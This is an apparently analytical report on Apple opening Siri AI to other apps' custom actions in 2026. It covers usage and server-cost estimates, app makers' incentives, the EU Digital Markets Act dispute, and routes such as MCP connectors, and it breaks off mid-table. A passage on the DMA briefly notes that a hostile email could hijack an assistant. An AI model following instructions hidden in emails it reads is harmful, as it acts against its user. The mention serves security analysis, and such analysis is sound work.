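The MacTechNews article *Apple nennt Zahlen zur Siri-Nutzung* points out that nobody outside Apple knows how many of the requests are simple commands, such as setting an alarm or switching on a lamp. Ternus didn't say what share of requests goes to Siri AI. If Apple counts a six-step dinner order as one request, the order adds as much to the total as a pasta timer. Apple may instead count every reply in a conversation separately, in which case an assistant that asks more questions would also raise the number.

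Apple's usage figure doesn't show how many requests reach other companies' apps, which is the number app makers need. If the share were 1% or 10%, both of which are guesses, those apps would get 25 million or 250 million requests a day. Almost none of the requests so far are for custom actions, because only developers and their internal testers can make those requests.

### Growth, devices and a rival

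At its June 2024 conference, Apple said Siri received 1.5 billion voice requests a day. The new figure of 2.5 billion is 67% higher after 27 months, or growth of about 25% a year. But Apple has not said whether the new figure includes typed requests. Typing to Siri became easier in that time, so typed requests could account for some of the increase.

The number of Apple devices also grew. Apple reported more than 2.2 billion active devices in early 2024, and on the November call Ternus put the total above 2.5 billion, in 东方财富网's translation. The table shows how much of the growth would remain under different assumptions about typing:

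| Typed share of the 2026 figure | Voice requests a day | Growth since 2024 | Growth per active device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 billion | 67% | 47% |
| 10% | 2.25 billion | 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 2.0 billion | 33% | 17% |

Even in the last row, people speak to Siri more than they did two years ago. Requests grew while Apple was delaying the new version and critics were calling the old one hopeless, so the growth doesn't show that people were satisfied. Some of it may come from AirPods and cars, where speaking is the only convenient way to make a request.

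Dividing 2.5 billion daily requests by 2.5 billion devices gives about one request per device per day. Siri handles roughly 29,000 requests a second worldwide. Many devices surely receive none on a given day. If a quarter of them received any, those would average four each. Someone with an iPhone, a Watch and an iPad has three devices, so the average per person is higher than one.

This average can't be applied to Siri AI. The assistant works only on certain devices and in certain languages and regions, and eligible users also have to join a waiting list, according to *苹果CEO特努斯：Siri每日处理超过25亿次请求，部分高级AI功能将收费* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). Siri AI is therefore available on well under 2.5 billion devices, and Apple has not disclosed how many run it.

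OpenAI gave nearly the same number for ChatGPT in July 2025, about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Both companies count what users send, so the figures are roughly comparable. ChatGPT reached that level more than a year before Rincon's announcement, without coming installed on every iPhone, and its figure has probably grown since. Its prompts are also likely to be longer, because many people use Siri for short commands such as turning off a light, and few use ChatGPT that way. These numbers make it easy to accept Rincon's claim that Siri is one of the most widely used assistants in the world, but they don't show that people bring it their difficult requests, as Apple now needs them to.

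### What Siri AI costs to run

A request handled on the phone costs Apple almost nothing, but one sent to a server uses expensive chips, whether Apple or Google houses them. Apple told analysts on 2 November that it will charge these server costs to its Services business, which includes iCloud and the App Store. Rijo puts that business's gross margin at 76%, meaning 76 cents of each dollar of sales remain after the direct costs of providing the services.

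Services brought in $31.6 billion in the quarter to 26 September. At that size, every extra $316 million of server costs in a quarter lowers the margin by one percentage point. Apple has disclosed neither the cost of a request nor the number that go to its servers, so the following figures only illustrate the scale. They assume 250 million server requests a day, a tenth of all Siri requests:

| Cost of one server request | Cost per quarter | Effect on the Services margin |
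|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $23 million | Less than 0.1 points |
| 1 cent | $228 million | 0.7 points |
| 5 cents | $1.1 billion | 3.6 points |

Short questions to an efficient model probably belong near the top of the table. The requests that app skills encourage would be further down, because each step may need another round with the model. If the Friday dinner request takes six rounds, it could cost several times as much as a question about the restaurant's opening hours. Apple therefore has a good reason to base the daily allowance on the complexity of requests as well as their number.

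Research is a separate and larger expense. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) puts Apple's research and development spending for the fiscal year at $45.8 billion, up 32%. For the last quarter of 2026, Apple expects total operating expenses of $20.4 billion to $20.8 billion, 11% to 13% more than a year earlier. Its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, attributed the rise to research and development, "in particular AI". The research money pays for developing products, and Apple would spend much of it even if nobody used Siri AI.

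Apple also expects its overall gross margin to fall from 47.9% to between 45% and 46%. Evans attributes this to the price of memory chips and the cost of rolling out Siri AI. Tariff refunds contributed about one point of the earlier margin, so without them the fall is between one and two points. Memory is probably the larger cause, since 东方财富网 calls it the main constraint on Apple's margins. Apple earned $132 billion in the year and can afford Siri AI at its present size, but wider use of long requests would be harder to afford.

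### Daily limits and paid access

Apple controls its server costs with daily limits on advanced requests, which are higher for most iCloud+ subscribers. On the November call, Apple told analysts that heavier users would be able to buy more capacity.

It is unclear whether this will be a new product. Apple could sell extra requests separately or steer people to a more expensive iCloud+ plan, which would match what it announced in September. If requests were sold separately, someone who already pays for storage could buy enough for one long Siri AI job instead of paying every month for a bigger plan with storage they may not need.

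Analysts asked whether Apple would offer more AI features through subscriptions. Wheatley reports that Ternus declined to describe future plans but said there were "lots of opportunities" to make money and named hardware as an example: "It offers a compelling reason for upgrading or switching." Anyone whose iPhone is too old for Siri AI would have to buy a newer one to use it.

Even a small effect on iPhone sales could be worth as much to Apple as a very popular paid tier, which would explain why he mentioned hardware first. Apple sold $254 billion worth of iPhones in the fiscal year. If Siri AI raised that by 1%, Apple would take in another $2.5 billion. A hypothetical $5 monthly charge would bring in the same amount if about 42 million people paid it for a full year. The difference in profit would be smaller, because phones cost far more to make than a subscription costs to sell.

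Apple defers part of the revenue from each device sale and records it over time, as it provides the software and services that come with the device. According to Rijo, that deferred revenue will now also cover Siri AI. The basic allowance has no monthly bill, but buyers pay towards it in the price of the device.

There is little evidence yet that Siri AI increases iPhone sales. iPhone revenue rose 17% in the September quarter, but Siri AI was available for only about the last 12 days. Apple's total sales in Greater China rose faster, by 21%, although mainland customers can't use Siri AI. The new phones, including Apple's first folding model, probably explain much more of the demand. The holiday quarter will be a better test, but an imperfect one, because Apple expects supply shortages to limit its sales.

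## Siri between users and apps: what app makers gain and risk

When the customer redirects her noodle order from the lock screen, the delivery company gets the new address, but she never sees its app, so the company can't suggest a dessert or show her an advertisement. Commentators call an assistant in this position an action layer. People tell it what they want, and it calls functions in apps they may never open.

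In *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search*, Siegler (2026) thinks the November opening could be Apple's most important announcement of the autumn. Siri could already open apps, but Siegler describes the new aim as "leveraging Siri so you don't have to".

### Asking instead of tapping

Siri can become an action layer only if app makers declare the actions people want and Siri AI runs them correctly. The actions must also finish without sending people into the app, and people must prefer asking Siri over tapping.

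Apple's design already lets an action finish outside the app, but it is unknown how reliably Siri AI will run custom actions. The evidence is weakest on whether people want to hand over their errands to an assistant.

In the week of Halloween, Uber and Uber Eats completed about 320 million rides and deliveries. AI assistants from other companies brought in about 500 of the deliveries and four of the rides, according to 爱范儿's *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), citing Uber's 4 November earnings call. That is roughly one order in 635,000. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said in late October that outside agents had brought the company a few hundred orders in total. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports negligible agent activity at Airbnb too.

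These figures count only completed orders, so they don't show how many people tried and gave up. 爱范儿 also points out that ChatGPT and Claude send the customer to Uber's own app to finish the booking, so using them saves little effort. With Siri AI, the app would already be on the phone and usually signed in, and the customer wouldn't have to leave the conversation. Customers don't have Siri AI's custom actions yet, so none of these orders could have come through them.

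The numbers are still concerning because ordering a car takes a few taps, and an assistant that needs half a minute and a confirmation may not be any quicker. Siri AI is more likely to be useful when someone is driving or carrying shopping, or when the task would take a lot of searching through menus.

Siegler argues that Apple's approach could preserve apps. OpenAI and Meta are building assistants that could make apps unnecessary, whereas Siri AI works through the apps a person has installed. When Siri AI uses a delivery company's app, the company still has its app on the phone, with the customer's account and its own payment system. For app makers worried about losing visits, Siri AI may therefore be a smaller threat than competing assistants.

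### The advice on *MacBreak Weekly*

TWiT's Apple podcast *MacBreak Weekly* (2026) discussed the opening of Siri to all apps in episode 1050 on 10 November. The hosts were Leo Laporte and Andy Ihnatko, and the guests were Doc Rock and Matthew Cassinelli, an automation specialist who was on the team behind Shortcuts when Apple acquired it.

TWiT labels its written summary of the discussion "AI-generated, human-reviewed", so its wording may not be the speakers' own.

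According to the summary, Cassinelli suggests that developers treat an app's menu bar as a list of possible intents and start with the ones people are likely to use through Siri. On a Mac, the menu bar holds most of an app's commands, already named and grouped. Developers would still have to narrow the list, since few people will ask aloud for "zoom in", and a large program has far more commands than the 40 tools Apple allows. An iPhone app has no menu bar, so a delivery company would have to work from its app's main buttons.

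Choosing the actions may well take longer than programming them. GoodBarber, whose software runs thousands of small organisations' apps, writes each intent once for all of them. In GoodBarber's *Our customers had already told us what Siri should say*, Dominique Siacci explains that writing an intent is now quick, and that the time goes into deciding what it should cover in apps as different as a radio station's and a pastry shop's. The company decided against sending owners a form, partly because every intent would stay empty until the owner filled it in.

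The summary also includes an unattributed prediction that full Siri AI support "will likely become a baseline expectation". Cassinelli, who offers in *App Intents Is The Engine Behind Some of the Most Delightful Experiences* to consult for companies adding App Intents, would benefit if it came true. The prediction is plausible for apps with close competitors, but customers won't expect the feature until they have used it somewhere, which can't happen before spring.

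According to the summary, the panel agreed that the technical foundations for an agentic Siri are now in place. That is fair for the part that chooses and combines actions when someone asks, but too generous for the background agents the summary also describes, because Apple has shown no way for Siri AI to pause a plan and resume it hours later. Bloomberg's report about Ternus and Federighi, which was also on the panel's list of topics, may have encouraged the optimism.

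### What an app earns when nobody opens it

Rijo quotes Apple as telling businesses that "more customers can discover and use apps just by asking". "Discover" overstates what the preview does, because the app must already be on the device. Siri AI could bring someone back to an app they had installed and forgotten, but Apple has described nothing that would introduce customers to new apps.

The claim that Siri saves users effort is easier to believe. Someone who wants last Friday's dinner again can ask for it in one sentence instead of scrolling through old orders, and may order more often as a result.

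Developers can also use this work beyond Siri, since Shortcuts, Spotlight and widgets rely on the same declarations. An "order again" action could be useful in Shortcuts even if hardly anyone asks Siri for it.

What a company loses depends mostly on how it makes money. AppleMagazine's *WWDC26 Puts Apple Intelligence Under Developer Pressure* gives Apple's own estimates of the commerce connected to App Store apps in 2024:

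| Source of revenue | Worldwide in 2024 | Effect if the customer never opens the app |
|---|---|---|
| Physical goods and services | More than $1 trillion | The company still gets the order but may sell fewer extras |
| Advertising inside apps | $150 billion | The company loses the chance to show the advertisement |
| Digital goods and services | $131 billion | It depends on whether people pay for the result or for time spent in the app |

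Advertising made up about 12% of the total of nearly $1.3 trillion. A restaurant is paid for a dinner however the order arrives, but a free weather app funded by banner ads earns nothing when Siri AI reads out its forecast. Many companies both sell a service and charge businesses for a prominent place on the screen.

Apps can move some of their selling into the conversation with Siri. A delivery app could return a view with a picture of a dessert, or ask whether the customer wants drinks. But someone listening through AirPods will put up with fewer offers than someone looking at a menu.

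The company would also learn less about its customers. In its own app, it can see that someone looked at three restaurants before choosing one. But when Siri AI finds a past order in the phone's index, the company sees only the new order.

Numeric Citizen (2026), in *The Siri AI paradox*, points out that Apple is asking developers to support a Siri that pushes their own apps into the background, and expects Apple, rather than the developers, to profit. That prediction is too sweeping, since a business like a pastry shop mostly wants to sell its products, but the worry is reasonable for a company whose main asset is the attention of people looking at its app.

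### Two booking apps and one table

Suppose a customer has two invented restaurant-booking apps on her phone, Tablecloth and Corner Seat. Both can book Marino's, an Italian restaurant, and both have declared a booking action. Since Siri AI considers only apps that she names or that the context points to, her choice of words could decide which company gets the booking:

| What she says | Likely result |
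|---|---|
| "Book Marino's on Tablecloth for four people, Friday at eight" | Tablecloth gets the booking because she named it |
| "Book this for Friday at eight, four people", while looking at Marino's in Corner Seat | Corner Seat gets it because its page is on the screen |
| "Where did we eat on Mum's birthday?", then "Book it again for Friday at eight" | The app that put her past booking in the index gets it |
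| "Book Marino's for four people, Friday at eight", from the Home Screen | Unclear |

The last request is probably the most natural, and Apple has explained it the least. Siri AI could ask which app to use, ask her to name one, or search for Marino's and find it in both. Her habits might not determine which app it uses, because booking a restaurant has no schema, and Apple hasn't described a setting for a default app.

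Tablecloth can improve its chances by indexing past bookings and by teaching customers to say its name. The name may be a handicap, as Telegram's may have been for podfeet.

Tablecloth might take part even though it loses visits, because it would keep most of its revenue from each booking. If restaurants pay it $1.50 for each diner, a table for four earns it $6. If it also makes an average of 40 cents per booking from restaurants that pay to appear at the top of its list, a booking in the app would be worth $6.40 and one through Siri AI would be worth $6.

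If Tablecloth stays out, some of the customers who want to book by voice will open its app anyway, and others will use Corner Seat. Losing a whole booking costs Tablecloth as much as losing the advertising income from 16 bookings, so joining pays if more than 6% of these customers would otherwise switch. That threshold isn't hard to reach when a direct rival is on the same phone.

Corner Seat can make the same calculation. If both companies join and keep their old market shares, each earns 40 cents less on every booking that moves to Siri AI, and neither can safely leave. Diners save some time either way, but the companies come out ahead only if the convenience leads customers who use Siri AI to book about 7% more often.

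By contrast, an app that earns its 40 cents entirely from advertising would earn nothing per request by joining, so the company would do better to stay out and keep the customers who still open the app. It might join anyway to keep people from deleting the app, or because they pay for a subscription.

### The rules Apple has not published

Developers can start building these integrations now, but Apple hasn't yet published the terms and usage policies for them. It also hasn't announced whether it will charge a commission, or fully explained how Siri AI chooses among apps that can do the same job.

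The gap in the terms predates the preview. In May, a developer whose app lets staff request time off asked on Apple's forum, in a thread titled *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, whether Siri had its own developer agreement, because the company's legal team wanted to see one. The developer had found only Section J of the general Apple Developer Program License Agreement, whereas Apple Maps has its own terms. The company has good reason to ask, because if Siri AI requests the wrong week off and an employee misses a shift, someone will have to handle the complaint.

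The terms could also exclude some actions. Siegler expects Apple to vet integrations when developers submit their apps, and doubts that it will allow everything. Banks and health companies have the most reason to wait. In 2025 Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple's engineers were worried about mistakes in banking and health, and Salman, in *Apple’s Siri Overhaul With App Intents, Coming In iOS 26.4 Next Year*, adds that Apple might leave those areas out. These reports concerned an earlier version of Siri, so the restriction may never appear. Still, a bank that builds a payment action this winter could find in April that it can't release the feature.

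Apple's usage policies would affect how app makers design an action more than whether they build one. For example, Apple might limit how an app promotes paid extras in its replies. A business that plans to recover lost advertising income by selling desserts in the conversation needs to know whether Apple will allow it.

A commission would most directly affect what app makers earn through Siri. NativeFirst's *Apple Wants You to Move Into Siri's New House* (2026), a post by a studio that makes Apple apps, relays a 9to5Mac report from 13 May that Apple told developers it would not charge for business arriving through Siri in the early stages, but did not rule out charging later. This account is second-hand and six months older than the preview, and Apple may have changed its plans since.

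If Apple took 15% of Tablecloth's booking fee, Tablecloth would keep $5.10 from a table for four. Joining would then pay only if at least 20% of the customers who wanted to book by voice would otherwise switch to Corner Seat. If Apple took 30%, that threshold would rise to 34%. Such a charge would break with Apple's usual practice. AppleMagazine reports that Apple earned no commission on more than 90% of the commerce connected to the App Store in 2024, largely because it involved physical goods, services and advertising. Restaurant bookings are among the services Apple usually doesn't charge for, which makes a commission on them less likely but also more alarming to the companies involved.

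How Siri AI chooses among apps determines whether an app maker's investment in working with it brings in any requests. AppleMagazine predicted before the June conference that developers would compete for "assistant relevance" as they once competed for a place on the Home Screen. Until developers know what improves that relevance, they can't tell whether to spend money on better descriptions, a fuller index or advertisements teaching people the app's name. Apple could also let companies pay for preference, as it does with advertisements in App Store search. It has announced no such plan for Siri AI, but a small booking company would want Apple to rule that out before relying on Siri for much of its business.

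NativeFirst recommends building App Intents now while keeping the app useful without Siri, so that a company can withdraw if the terms are bad. That seems right for most developers, because three or four well-chosen actions will work in Shortcuts whatever Apple decides. It makes less sense to redesign a business around orders placed through Siri AI before Apple has said what it will charge.

### Who has joined and who has held back

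Apple first opened Siri to other companies in 2016, through SiriKit. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) reported in June that Apple was retiring SiriKit and giving developers two to three years to move to App Intents. A company that built for SiriKit at the start therefore got about ten years of use from the design, a decent lifespan for software, before Apple asked it to rebuild.

Apple has said little about how many developers took part. It says "thousands of developers" have integrated with Siri, but doesn't separate Siri AI from earlier versions. AppleMagazine puts the total number of Apple developers in the millions, and even 10,000 would be only half a percent of two million. Such a small share is weak evidence of low enthusiasm, because most developers had no category that suited them. Flighty, a flight-tracking app, wanted to join in the summer and asked Apple to add a category for flights.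 It can now write its own actions instead.

Developers also tend to wait for a public release. In a July podcast transcribed in Cassinelli's *WVFRM's complete conversation about App Intents and the new Siri*, the hosts recalled that few apps adopted Liquid Glass, Apple's recent visual redesign, during the summer test period. Many popular apps followed once the new system came out in September. If custom actions follow the same course, the number of integrations this winter will be a poor predictor of the number next summer.

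WhatsApp and Ford let Siri AI use their apps, but in July Tesla's own app didn't, so Siri AI got Tesla battery levels from the independent app Tessie. Cult of Mac's *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* describes support at that stage as inconsistent and notes that Apple had published no list of compatible apps. Tesla may simply not have added support yet. But the case shows that a large company can't always keep Siri AI away from its customers' data by not supporting it, because a smaller developer with access to the same data may handle the request.

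Some of the biggest Chinese companies have hesitated because of a possible commission, according to a report relayed by NativeFirst. The report lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies Apple was courting. Those holding back lose little by waiting, since Siri AI isn't available in mainland China.

Uber and DoorDash have commented on outside agents in general. Those agents bring in so few orders that neither company has an urgent reason to join Apple's plan or refuse it. A company in their position could reasonably build a few actions as a precaution and spend its advertising budget elsewhere.

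Google's choice may matter more to iPhone owners than any of these, because so many keep their email, calendar and photos with Google. On the July podcast, David Imel complained that Siri could open Gmail but couldn't send a message from it, and said Siri would be "half useless" without Google's support. Gmail shows ads, so Imel had asked Cassinelli whether Google would want Siri to give people their information without opening the app. In Imel's account, Cassinelli agreed that this was a real conflict but thought Google was preparing for a future in which such ads were not its main source of income and a good experience mattered more than getting people to open the app. Imel found that more convincing for small developers than for Google.

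The hosts also wondered whether Google might gain by keeping its apps out of Siri, since a weaker Siri could make Android phones more attractive. But one host said he would probably change email apps if Gmail didn't work with Siri, and another pointed out that people will change email apps before they change phones. Switching email apps is unusually easy because another app can connect to the same Gmail account. Users are less likely to leave Google Photos, so Google could keep it out of Siri at less risk.

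Even if Google declines to connect Gmail to Siri AI, Siri AI can read an email open on the screen. Willison suggested in June that screen reading could mean Apple doesn't need special code in every app. It can help a user who wants a summary of the open message, but Siri AI still needs Google to provide the connection to find last month's hotel booking or send a reply from Gmail.

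## The European Union dispute and rival assistants on the iPhone

Google's decision about Gmail won't make a difference on iPhones in the European Union, because Apple withholds Siri AI from iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in all 27 member countries. A customer in Lyon can use her Mac to ask Siri AI in French about her noodle order, but her iPhone, which shows the courier's progress, has only the older Siri.

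The Watch is affected because Siri AI on a Watch needs a paired iPhone that also runs it, according to Apple's 8 June statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Apple doesn't sell its HomeView display in the EU either, as Schwuchow (2026) noted in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. On 8 November, mobiFlip's *Apple* (2026) ruled out a German launch before the new year, and the restriction still appears to be in place in early December.

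Users in China are waiting too, as Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, but there the obstacle is Chinese regulation.

### What the law requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as gatekeepers for particular services. Apple's designated services are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The Commission has not designated macOS or visionOS, so Apple could release Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro without meeting the DMA's gatekeeper duties, as Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe*.

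Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to give other companies effective access, free of charge, to the operating system features that its own services use. For Siri AI, the Commission says Apple must offer third parties "equivalent features", subject to the user's consent. The duty would apply from the day Siri AI appeared on EU iPhones. Fines for breaching it can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual sales, which for Apple would be more than $25 billion even if only iPhone sales counted.

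Article 6(7) also lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system, provided they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them. Much of the dispute is about how far that exception goes.

### Two accounts of the same 18 months

In June Apple said the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would force it to give any assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. A rival could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing oversight. Apple had proposed a safer alternative, the Trusted System Agent, which would sit between rival assistants and the phone. Apple had offered to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the new software gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

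Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave a different account the next day. He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, and compared granting one to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Associated Press). The Commission adds on its website that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law.

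Both sides seem to be describing the same plan. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* identifies Regnier's "exemption" as Apple's 18-month rollout. During that time, Siri AI could have redirected a dinner order while rivals waited for some or all of the same access. "Exemption" is a fair word for this, though it leaves out what Apple offered at the end of the 18 months.

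Whether Apple's proposal was "concrete" is also open to dispute. Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent in November 2025 but had not built it, and wanted approval before starting, according to Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*. A company might reasonably want a regulator to accept a design before paying to build it, though a regulator might also reasonably hesitate to approve software that doesn't exist. Outsiders can't judge how detailed the design was, because the Commission's competition department refused a request for the correspondence, published as *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*.

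### Should a rival get the same access?

The customer in Lyon may prefer another company's assistant. To send tonight's noodle order to a new address, that assistant would need to find the order in the Spotlight semantic index and call the delivery app's address-change action, as Siri AI does outside the EU.

Apple's security argument is strongest for the index. Siri AI searches it on the phone, and Apple has built its servers so that they don't keep requests. A rival with the same access could copy years of messages to servers that Apple doesn't control, and nobody could get them back. The customer would have consented, perhaps with a single tap when installing the app, but the other people in those conversations would not have. A hostile email could also hijack a badly protected assistant, so the phone's security would depend on the least secure assistant installed.

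The argument is weaker for actions. When Siri AI calls an intent, the system assesses the risk, the phone enforces the lock, and the delivery app can demand confirmation in its own code. These checks don't depend on which company's model chose the action. Apple could require rival assistants to go through the same checks, and could show the confirmation itself so that a hijacked assistant couldn't approve its own request. Siri AI can also be hijacked, since it reads the same emails.

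The phone could share even the index in part, for example by searching it for "the noodles" and giving the rival assistant only the one matching order. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's proposal would have limited the data that assistants could access, so Apple seems to have had something similar in mind. A determined company could still rebuild much of the index by asking thousands of questions, so the phone would need to limit searches and show the user what it had shared. But if Apple believes its own design would be safe, it objects to opening the phone before that design is ready.

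Apple already accepts more risk on the Mac, where Claude and Codex can move the pointer and type commands. Apple could reply that iPhones have never let one app control another, so people trust them with more. That is a good reason to open the iPhone carefully, but not to keep rivals out permanently.

The competition argument begins with the delivery company, which wrote the address-change action and would presumably welcome an order from any assistant. If only Siri AI can call the action, a rival with a better model still can't change the address, and the customer gets used to asking Siri AI. App makers then write their descriptions and skills for Siri AI and test them with Apple's tools, which makes it harder for a competitor to catch up. The Commission fears that 18 months of this could entrench Apple in a new market. Regnier said it was not for gatekeepers "to decide who gets to innovate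 in Europe" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

There is little evidence yet that such habits are forming. Assistants have brought Uber very few orders, and ChatGPT became popular without being preinstalled on iPhones. But Uber's experience also partly supports the Commission, because access to app actions would let a rival assistant complete an order without sending the customer to Uber's app. The DMA is also meant to prevent markets from closing to rivals, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for that to happen before it acts.

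The Commission has the better case on actions, because the most important safeguards are already outside the assistant, but Apple's case is stronger on the index, at least against unrestricted access. Even so, a rival that could call an action but not find the right order would be a poor substitute for Siri AI, so Apple can't settle the dispute by opening actions alone.

### How the Commission handled Google

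In July 2026 the Commission decided a similar case about Google's Android, which Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) analyses. Google must open 12 kinds of feature to rival assistants, including taking actions inside other apps and searching app data stored on the device, the two kinds of access at issue on the iPhone. Others let a rival start by voice or keep working in the background, because an assistant that can act in apps is still at a disadvantage if it is harder to reach.

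The decision also lets Google require certification for five of the most sensitive features, including both of those. A rival may have to show that its assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

This is more control than the Commission had allowed Apple in an earlier case about opening iPhone features to other companies' watches and headphones. In that case, the Commission held that Apple could restrict access only to protect the system's integrity, because lawmakers had considered and rejected security and data protection as grounds. It also said that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits. Apple's complaint about an "extreme interpretation" therefore had some basis in June, before the Google decision. That month, MLex reported, a Commission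 official named Wezembeek called the security objections a "non-argument", saying that the DMA lets companies protect their systems and users. The permission she described was broader than what the Commission had given Apple in the earlier case.

The Google decision also makes a transition period seem more reasonable. Google has about 13 months, until August 2027, to open most of the features, and until August 2028 to open one that detects a spoken wake word. Gemini can stay on Android phones in the meantime. The cases differ because Gemini was already in use when the Commission stepped in, while Apple wanted to launch a new product before opening its system. Still, certification with a firm deadline seems the most likely basis for a compromise. The Google decision doesn't bind Apple, but the Commission could open the same kind of proceeding for Siri AI. The Commission would have six months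 to finish it, and the decision would carry no fine.

### When Siri AI might reach EU iPhones

Relations have improved since June. The Commission described a call between Tim Cook and its executive vice-president Virkkunen as "a constructive exchange", according to The Standard's *EU says it held constructive talks with Apple CEO Cook*. By October, Apple was also describing its work with the EU as constructive in a footnote to its product announcements. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reports that the podcaster Malte Kirchner said he had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than the footnote suggested.

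Forecasts of Siri AI's EU launch are mostly guesses. mobiFlip expects it in March 2027, assuming Siri AI leaves beta then. *Siri AI : votre iPhone en sera privé jusqu'au printemps 2027* (Aymeric, 2026) reports that Bloomberg expected no launch before 2027 and thought the wait could be much longer. Aymeric's own best case is spring, because the first Apple Intelligence features reached EU iPhones about five months after their American launch. But if Apple really waited for approval before starting on the Trusted System Agent, the software is unlikely to be finished by spring. A spring launch would then probably require the Commission to accept some delay for rivals after all.

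Bloomberg also reported that Apple had counted on frustrated customers to turn public opinion against the regulators. mobiFlip suspects that Apple blamed the EU partly because Siri AI wasn't finished. Siri AI's lack of German support makes the suspicion plausible for Germany, but the suspicion doesn't explain why a French speaker can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone.

### Building for customers elsewhere

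Apple's ban on testing Siri AI on iPhones in the EU applies even to developers whose customers all live in America.

Noel133708, who raised this on Apple's forum, suggested a remote device supplied by Apple or a controlled testing mode, and did not want to get around the regional block. Apple's engineer addressed neither idea and only linked to the form for interoperability requests. Companies use that form to request access to iOS and iPadOS features under EU rules, so it is an unusual suggestion for someone who wants to try out an app.

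The exchange took place before Apple opened Siri AI to custom actions. The problem has grown since, because custom actions need more testing than schemas do. A Mac can help with the wording, but it can't show how an action behaves on a locked iPhone, or whether Siri AI connects "change the address" with a Live Activity. A company with only an iPhone app would first have to get it running on a Mac. A developer at a larger company can ask a colleague in Boston to test the app, but someone working alone in Berlin may have no one to ask.

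Apple nevertheless announced in November that the preview "enables any developer to integrate their app with Siri AI". Rui Carmo, whom Tsai quotes, saw no hope of using Siri AI on iOS in the EU and called the announcement "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous". Carmo's complaint covers the whole announcement but applies most strongly to the word "any". Tsai made the same point by putting "All" in quotation marks in the title of the post. Apple's sentence is defensible if "integrate" means writing the code, which a developer in Berlin can do, but it misleads anyone who expects to try the result on a phone.

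### What rival assistants can do now

A rival assistant on an iPhone is an ordinary app. It can answer questions and work with whatever the user gives it, but it doesn't have Siri AI's access to other apps:

| Device | Siri AI | Rival assistants |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone outside the EU and China | Can search the index and call declared actions, with custom actions still in testing | No equivalent access to the index or to other apps' actions |
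| iPhone in the EU | Not available | No equivalent access |
| Mac, including in the EU | Can search the index and call declared actions, with custom actions still in testing | Some can operate apps by moving the pointer and typing commands |

Because Apple has withheld Siri AI in the EU, no assistant on iPhones there has this access. This keeps Siri AI from gaining a lead over rival assistants in the EU, but it doesn't give those rivals any new access. Outside the EU, where the DMA doesn't apply, Siri AI has the advantage that the Commission wants to prevent.

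Siri can pass requests to ChatGPT through Apple's partnership with OpenAI. In March, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that Apple planned to let Siri pass requests to competing services too in iOS 27. The reported plan concerned a narrower kind of access than the ability to act through apps. A chatbot that receives a question from Siri can suggest what to have for dinner, but receiving the question doesn't let it order the meal.

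The November preview moves in the same direction by letting the maker of a rival assistant declare the assistant's actions, such as researching a question, so that Siri AI can call them like those of any other app. Siri AI would still decide when to call the rival, and the rival couldn't redirect the noodle delivery.

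## How Apple's approach compares with Google's, OpenAI's and Amazon's

Rival assistants can't call the delivery app's actions on an iPhone, but they can reach the noodle order through the delivery company's servers or website. An assistant can change the address in three ways: by calling an action the app declares on the device, calling the company's server, or operating the screen as the customer would. Apple relies on declared actions, while Google, OpenAI and Amazon use different mixes of the three.

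### Three routes to one order

When an app declares an action, the phone runs it, and the assistant can use information already on the phone, such as which delivery is showing on the lock screen. The app's developer has to write and test the code for each platform, because an intent written for the iPhone doesn't work on Android. If the developer hasn't declared any actions, or the customer has deleted the app, the assistant can't perform the action.

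A connector goes to the company's server instead. The best-known standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. The company runs a program on its server that lists its tools, with a description and the inputs for each. The assistant fetches the list, its model picks a tool, and the assistant sends a message like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
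  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "change_delivery_address",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "48213",
      "new_address": "12 Mill Lane",
      "courier_note": "The bell is broken"
    }
  }
}
```

The customer normally has to sign in to link her account. The server should then check that the dinner order is hers before it changes the address and returns a result. She can do this from a laptop without having the app, and the company can use much of the same code for every assistant that supports MCP.

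The server can't access what's on her phone, though. If she asks to "change the address" without naming a company, the assistant can't use her lock screen to guess which linked account she means. The link can also expire, and a company may offer fewer functions through a connector than in its own app.

Operating the screen requires no work from the company. The assistant takes a screenshot, or reads the underlying structure of the page, and chooses a single action, such as tapping a button or typing text. It then checks the result and repeats the process until the job is done. A redesigned page, a pop-up or a request for a login code can stop it. It may also finish the wrong job, for example by editing the customer's saved home address instead of tonight's order.

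Companies can still object to this route. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon's site for its users.

| | Declared action | Connector | Screen or web page |
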